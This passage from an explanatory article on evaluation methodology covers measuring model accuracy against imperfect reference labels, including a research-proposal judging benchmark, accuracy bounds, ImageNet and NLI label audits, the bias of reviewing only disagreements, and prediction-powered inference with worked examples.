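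Before discussion, researchers choosing the better of two proposals agreed with someone outside their discussion pair 53% of the time, about what guessing would give. After discussion, they agreed 49% of the time across all judgments. Agreement reached 68% only for judgments that researchers made with strong confidence after the discussion.

The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. The reference label for each pair is the preference of one researcher who was strongly confident after discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate, partly by comparing scores from different people, that other researchers would agree with these labels 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

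Baig and colleagues found that the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, and only Fable 5 did better than chance, narrowly. Its score rose from 48% at its lowest reasoning effort to 60% at its highest. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

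Opus 4.6 had written each proposal in response to a question. The instructions told judges not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often did, which clearly caused some of their mistakes. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, accuracy on the 18 pairs that shared a question rose by 17 percentage points. On the 74 pairs with different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%.

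Examples of the researchers' past choices helped some models but not others. The models' explanations show that they often used the examples to find simple rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. Such a rule can predict one person's scores without helping to recognise good research.

The results show that these models are poor substitutes for this group of researchers, but they don't show that the models would choose worse research. Each reference label is one person's opinion, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which ones work. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and pointed out that the models could not search the web. More time and better tools might change both sets of judgments. Carrying out even a small sample of the proposals would provide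 outcomes for scoring both the researchers and the models.

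## Measuring accuracy when the reference labels are imperfect

A score against majority labels can't show whether a model has removed the annotators' errors or learned to repeat them, because a model that avoids an error the majority made is marked wrong.

In the thousand made-up cases from the first section, the majority of a very large pool of annotators is right on the 800 ordinary cases and wrong on the 200 deceptive ones. The table shows how four models would score against the majority's labels.

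| Model | Score against majority label | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80% | 100% |
| Right on every ordinary case and half of the deceptive ones | 90% | 90% |
| Always gives the majority's answer | 100% | 80% |
| Gives the majority's answer except on 200 ordinary cases | 80% | 60% |

As in the replacement tests, the model that copies the majority ranks first, and the best and worst models tie for last.

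### How far a score can be from the truth

Suppose the reference label is right on a share $a$ of yes/no items, and the model matches it on a share $m$. Let $x$ be the share of items on which the reference is right and the model matches it. The other three combinations follow by subtraction:

| | Model matches | Model differs |
|---|---|---|
| Reference right | $x$ | $a - x$ |
| Reference wrong | $m - x$ | $1 - a - m + x$ |

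The model is right when it matches a right label or differs from a wrong one, so its accuracy is $1 - a - m + 2x$. None of the four shares can be negative. This means that $x$ is at most the smaller of $a$ and $m$, and at least $a + m - 1$ or zero, whichever is larger. Putting these limits into the formula gives

$$|a + m - 1| \le \text{accuracy} \le 1 - |a - m|$$

If $a$ and $m$ are both 0.85, the model's accuracy can be anywhere from 0.70 to 1.00. Out of 100 items, the reference is wrong on 15 and the model differs from it on 15. If these are the same 15 items, the model is always right. If they are different items, the model repeats 15 wrong labels and differs from 15 right ones. With more than two options, the same limits apply if $a + m$ is at least 1.

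If a share $a$ of the reference labels are correct, a model that scores $m > a$ against them must repeat the reference's errors on at least a share $m - a$ of all items. The top model on RVL-CDIP, a dataset of scanned pages, scores higher than the share of the dataset's labels that are correct, so it must repeat some of the wrong ones.

A project can get a single figure instead of a range by assuming that the model and the reference make errors independently. The model's accuracy is then $(a + m - 1)/(2a - 1)$. With both values at 0.85, this equals 1, so the project would conclude that its model is perfect. For the model that copies the majority in the thousand cases, the formula gives 133%, an impossible result that shows the assumption is false. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to evaluate medical tests without a perfect reference, lists seven methods that correct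 a test's results using the reference's known error rates. One of them gives upper and lower bounds. Bounds are safer for a model trained on the same annotators' labels, because its errors are unlikely to be independent of theirs.

### What agreement implies about annotators

These bounds require an estimate of how often the reference is right. Agreement between annotators isn't enough to estimate this, but it does set an upper limit on the average annotator's accuracy. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) proves this limit without using any correct answers.

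Two annotators who are both right must give the same label, so they agree at least as often as they are both right. The proof assumes that when one annotator is right, another is at least as likely to be right as usual. Annotators $i$ and $j$, with accuracies $p_i$ and $p_j$, are then both right at least $p_i p_j$ of the time. Averaging over all pairs of $K$ annotators gives

$$\bar{p}^{\,2} \le \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} P(i \text{ and } j \text{ agree})$$

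So the average accuracy $\bar{p}$ can't exceed the square root of the average agreement. If annotators agree on 81% of items, they are right at most 90% of the time on average. The average agreement includes each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves, which raises the limit when there are few annotators. Leaving out those self-pairs lowers the limit, but the result is reliable only for larger groups.

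In the thousand cases, two annotators agree 66% of the time, so the limit on their accuracy is 81%, while their real accuracy is 70%. Two very large panels always agree, so their limit is 100%, which doesn't rule out any level of accuracy.

Xu and colleagues used the limit to look for models that outperform the average annotator. On the sentence-pair dataset SNLI, the limit was 90.4%, and SemBERT, a 2020 model, scored 91.9% against the majority label. The comparison is valid only if this score doesn't overstate SemBERT's accuracy. It doesn't if, on items where the majority label is wrong, the model gives the right answer at least as often as it repeats the wrong one.

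The researchers confirmed this condition on pictures of coloured shapes, where the task was to find the most common colour or shape. A computer generated the pictures, so the right answers were known and the models did not need to learn from annotators. The condition is less certain for models trained on SNLI, which do learn from annotators. The researchers recommend collecting a small set of correct labels to test the assumptions.

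### Audits of test labels

*Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) audited the labels of ImageNet's validation images. Image models proposed labels for the images, and five annotators judged whether each proposed label fitted. The researchers combined the judgments with Dawid and Skene's algorithm and allowed an image to have several correct labels. The original labels scored 90.02% against the new ones. Two models scored 90.55% and 90.54%, so they were slightly more accurate than the original labels used to grade them.

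Gains on the old labels had also become less meaningful. An extra point on the old labels corresponded to 0.86 points on the new ones in the less accurate half of the models, but only 0.51 in the more accurate half.

Some models had learned which of several correct labels ImageNet tends to use. Most of the images labelled "desktop computer" also show a monitor and a keyboard. A model that chose at random among the correct labels would match the original label on about 30% of these images, but one of the best models matched it on 71%.

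The 2026 relabelling by Volkov and colleagues shows more directly how training on the old labels affects a model. EVA-02 was trained on ImageNet's training labels, SigLIP2-g was trained mainly on captioned images, and GPT-5.4 is a general-purpose model. The table combines the researchers' results for images with one label and images with several, and leaves out images that show none of the 1,000 classes.

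| | GPT-5.4 | SigLIP2-g | EVA-02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the old labels | 72.5% | 86.7% | 91.3% |
| Score on the new labels | 77.6% | 89.0% | 91.4% |
| New score where the old label was right | 81% | 94% | 97% |
| New score where the old label was wrong | 44% | 40% | 34% |

EVA-02 has by far the highest accuracy where the old labels were right and the lowest where they were wrong. Of the 4,150 images with a wrong old label, it answered about 1,400 correctly. Its scores imply that it repeated the wrong label on at least 1,370, so it barely meets the condition for its score not to overstate its accuracy, if it meets it at all.

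GPT-5.4's five-point gain comes partly from corrected mistakes and partly from credit for naming a second object that the old labels left out. The annotators could also see suggestions from other models, which Volkov and colleagues acknowledge may have nudged them towards certain labels.

The researchers also estimated label errors in six newer test sets built on ImageNet's classes, without relabelling them, by looking at images on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g gave the same answer. On ImageNet images from the classes that ImageNetV2 uses, those shared answers were wrong 4.7% of the time. On ImageNetV2, the two models agreed on 6,801 images and contradicted the label on 11.2% of them. If the models are equally reliable on both sets, the extra 6.4%, about 436 images, comes from wrong labels. The true number could be higher, because this method can't detect a wrong label that both models repeat.

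### Finding label errors with language models

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, used language models to audit four datasets that test whether a text is consistent with its source. They combined the answers of GPT-4, PaLM 2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with four different prompts, on 160 items per dataset. Two of the researchers then relabelled every item on which the combined answer differed from the original label. They worked separately, without seeing the original label or the combined answer, and afterwards discussed their disagreements.

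| Dataset | Models disagreed with the label | Researchers found the label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| VitaminC (fact-checking) | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% |

The original label was therefore right in more than half of the disagreements on every dataset except BEGIN. The models' confidence helped to identify the wrong labels. When the models were more than 95% confident in a different answer, over two-thirds of the original labels were wrong.

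Correcting the labels changed the models' ranking. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%, moving it from third to first among nine models. DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model that the researchers had trained on other items from the same datasets, fell from 76% to 73% and from second to eighth. Both changes fit the idea that DeBERTa had learned some of the datasets' errors, but the way the researchers chose items for review also favoured GPT-4.

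### What a review of disagreements misses

Nahum and colleagues kept the original label wherever the combined models agreed with it. With yes/no labels, every correction therefore changed a label to the models' answer, so corrections could raise the models' score but never lower it. Any error the models shared with the original labels stayed in the test set and counted as correct.

Beyer and colleagues took a similar shortcut. If every model they used for proposals agreed with an image's original label, they kept the label without showing the image to an annotator. This cut the number of images to annotate from 50,000 to 24,889, but it meant that no annotator checked the remaining labels.

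Suppose a model correctly labels 760 ordinary cases and 50 deceptive ones, so its true accuracy on the thousand cases is 81%. On the other 150 deceptive cases, it repeats the majority's mistake.

| | Majority label right | Majority label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model matches the label | 760 | 150 |
| Model differs from the label | 40 | 50 |

The model scores 91% against the majority labels. Experts then review the 90 cases where the two differ and correct 50 labels, which reduces the number of wrong labels from 200 to 150. But the model's score rises to 96%, even further above its true accuracy of 81%. The 15-point gap consists entirely of the 150 errors that the model shares with the labels, which nobody reviewed.

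Evaluators of medical tests call this practice discrepant resolution. They compare a new test with an imperfect older one and use a third test only on patients for whom the first two disagree. The US Food and Drug Administration warned about it in 2007, giving it special attention among the inappropriate practices discussed in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* reports that experts typically advise against it because the resulting estimates are biased.

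A random sample avoids the problem because it includes cases on which the model and the majority agree. In a random sample of 190 cases, experts would find about 28 shared errors, and the model's accuracy would be close to 81%, with a margin of error of about 5.6 points.

The project could also review all 90 disagreements and a random 100 of the 910 agreements. Experts would overturn about 16 or 17 of those 100, which again scales up to about 150 shared errors and an accuracy of 81%. This takes the same total number of reviews, but the margin of error is slightly wider, at about 6.6 points, because most of the uncertainty is in the agreements. Reviewing every disagreement is therefore not the most efficient way to measure accuracy, though it is good for fixing labels.

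Finding rare shared errors takes a larger sample. If 1% of the labels annotators agreed on are wrong, a random sample of 50 has about a 40% chance of containing at least one of them, compared with about 95% for a sample of 300.

### Correcting a model's count with a random sample

A random sample can also correct a model's estimate for a whole collection. Suppose a model labels 10,000 comments and marks 30% of them as toxic. Experts then label a random sample of 400 of these comments and mark 39% as toxic, while the model had marked 32% of the same sample. The model's rate in the sample is seven percentage points too low, so the corrected estimate for the whole collection is 30% + 7%, or 37%.

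The experts' figure of 39% is also a reasonable estimate. But the model labeled 32% of the sample toxic, compared with 30% of the whole collection, so the sample probably happened to include a slightly larger share of toxic comments. The correction adjusts for this.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this idea into a general method that also works for medians and regression coefficients. For a mean or a percentage, survey statisticians already knew it as the difference estimator. If $f$ is the model's label, $Y$ the expert's label, $N$ the number of unchecked items and $n$ the number of checked ones, the estimate is

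$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde{X}_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(Y_i - f(X_i)\bigr)$$

and its 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat{\theta} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{Y-f}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{Y-f}$ is the variance of the gap between the two labels, and $\sigma^2_f$ is the variance of the model's labels. For simplicity, the calculations below treat all 10,000 comments as unchecked.

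Suppose that, in the sample, the experts and the model both mark 30% of the comments, the model alone marks 2%, and the experts alone mark 9%. The variance of the gap is 0.11 − 0.07², or about 0.105, and the variance of the model's labels is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The interval is 37% ± 3.3 points. The experts' sample alone would give 39% ± 4.8 points. Treating the model's labels as correct would give 30% ± 0.9 points, which is the narrowest interval but clearly too low.

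The same calculation can correct a model's measured accuracy. The project scores the model against the majority labels on every item, then uses the random sample to estimate how much higher or lower its score would be against the experts' labels.

### Conditions for the correction

The method works with any model, however inaccurate, because the sample is used to measure the model's errors. But the sample has to represent the whole collection. If experts check only easy comments, or only those the model is unsure about, the measured gap may not apply to the rest. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe extensions for some cases where the checked comments differ from the rest in known ways.

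The model must also be independent of the checked items, and *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the guarantee depends on this. A model trained on the checked items will usually make fewer errors on them than elsewhere, so the correction will be too small. Choosing a prompt or setting by its results on those items can have the same effect. Photographs that specialists adjudicated for tuning a network should therefore not also be used to correct for its errors.

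Sometimes a project has so few expert labels that it needs them for training as well as for the correction. It could train the model on half of them and use the other half for the correction. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) offers an alternative that gave narrower and more stable intervals than this split.

The experts' labels also have to be right. If the experts make the same mistake as the model, the measured gap doesn't include that mistake, and the confidence interval will be centered on a wrong value and too narrow.

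### How many items to check

The number of items experts must check depends mainly on how well the model's labels predict theirs. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for large collections. The model reduces the number of expert labels needed by a fraction of about $R^2$, the squared correlation between the two sets of labels, so an $R^2$ of 0.5 cuts the number roughly in half.

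For yes/no labels, a project can estimate $R^2$ in advance from three figures: the share of items that are truly positive ($p$), the share of positives that the model catches ($s$), and the share of negatives that it correctly clears ($c$). The model then marks a share $p_f = sp + (1-c)(1-p)$ of items as positive, and

$$R^2 = \frac{(sp - p\,p_f)^2}{p(1-p)\,p_f(1-p_f)}$$

In the toxic comments example, $p$ is 39%, and the model catches 77% of toxic comments and clears 97% of the others. This gives an $R^2$ of 0.59. The table uses the full formula from Chen and colleagues, which also accounts for the limited size of the collection.

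| Target margin of error | Expert labels alone | With the model's labels on 10,000 comments |
|---|---|---|
| ± 5 points | About 370 | About 150 |
| ± 3 points | About 1,020 | About 440 |
| ± 2 points | About 2,280 | About 1,060 |

A model can have high accuracy and a low $R^2$. If 2% of comments are toxic, a model that correctly labels 80% of the toxic comments and 98% of the others has an accuracy of 97.6% but an $R^2$ of only 0.35. Most of its correct labels are on harmless comments, and more than half of the comments it marks as toxic are harmless.

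Majority labels can be even less useful for estimating a model's accuracy. The model that scored 91% against the majority labels in the previous example was right on 81% of cases, and the squared correlation between matching the majority and being right is 0.04. When shared errors are this common, even a majority label for every item would reduce the number of expert checks a project needs by about 4% at most.

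With a correlation this weak, the original correction does more harm than good. It would need about 23% more expert checks than simply using the experts' labels, even with an unlimited number of majority labels. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by giving the model's labels a weight, $\lambda$:

$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(\bar{f}_{\text{all}} - \bar{f}_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is the experts' average in the sample, and the other two terms are the model's averages over the whole collection and over the sample. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 leaves the model out. The best weight in this example is about 0.28.

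The project has to estimate that weight from the same small set of expert labels, which adds error. *PPI++* claims that its intervals always improve on those from expert labels alone, but *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this holds only for large samples. For normally distributed data and a very large collection, the method helps only if the correlation is above $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, where $n$ is the number of checked items. The threshold is 0.24 for 20 checked items and 0.14 for 50. Yes/no labels have a more complicated threshold, but the method is similarly least dependable when there are few expert labels.

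Using the same items to choose the weight and to calculate the estimate also tends to make the confidence interval too narrow. Mani and colleagues analyse the remedy of splitting the checked items in two, using each half to choose the weight for the other, and averaging the two results. Splitting the items removes the bias, but the method then needs a higher correlation to help.

### When the experts are divided

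All these corrections assume that each item has one right answer. If experts can't agree on one, forcing them to choose a label makes the corrected accuracy estimate look more certain than it is.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* proposes reporting bounds in such cases, using disagreement between language models as a rough sign of which texts are ambiguous. In the simplest case, if 33% of comments are clearly toxic and another 8% could reasonably go either way, the share of toxic comments is between 33% and 41%. Checking more comments would make both bounds more precise but would not narrow the gap between them. Clearer labelling rules or a decision about whose judgment should count might narrow it. The range also depends on finding the ambiguous comments, and disagreement between models won't reveal all of them.
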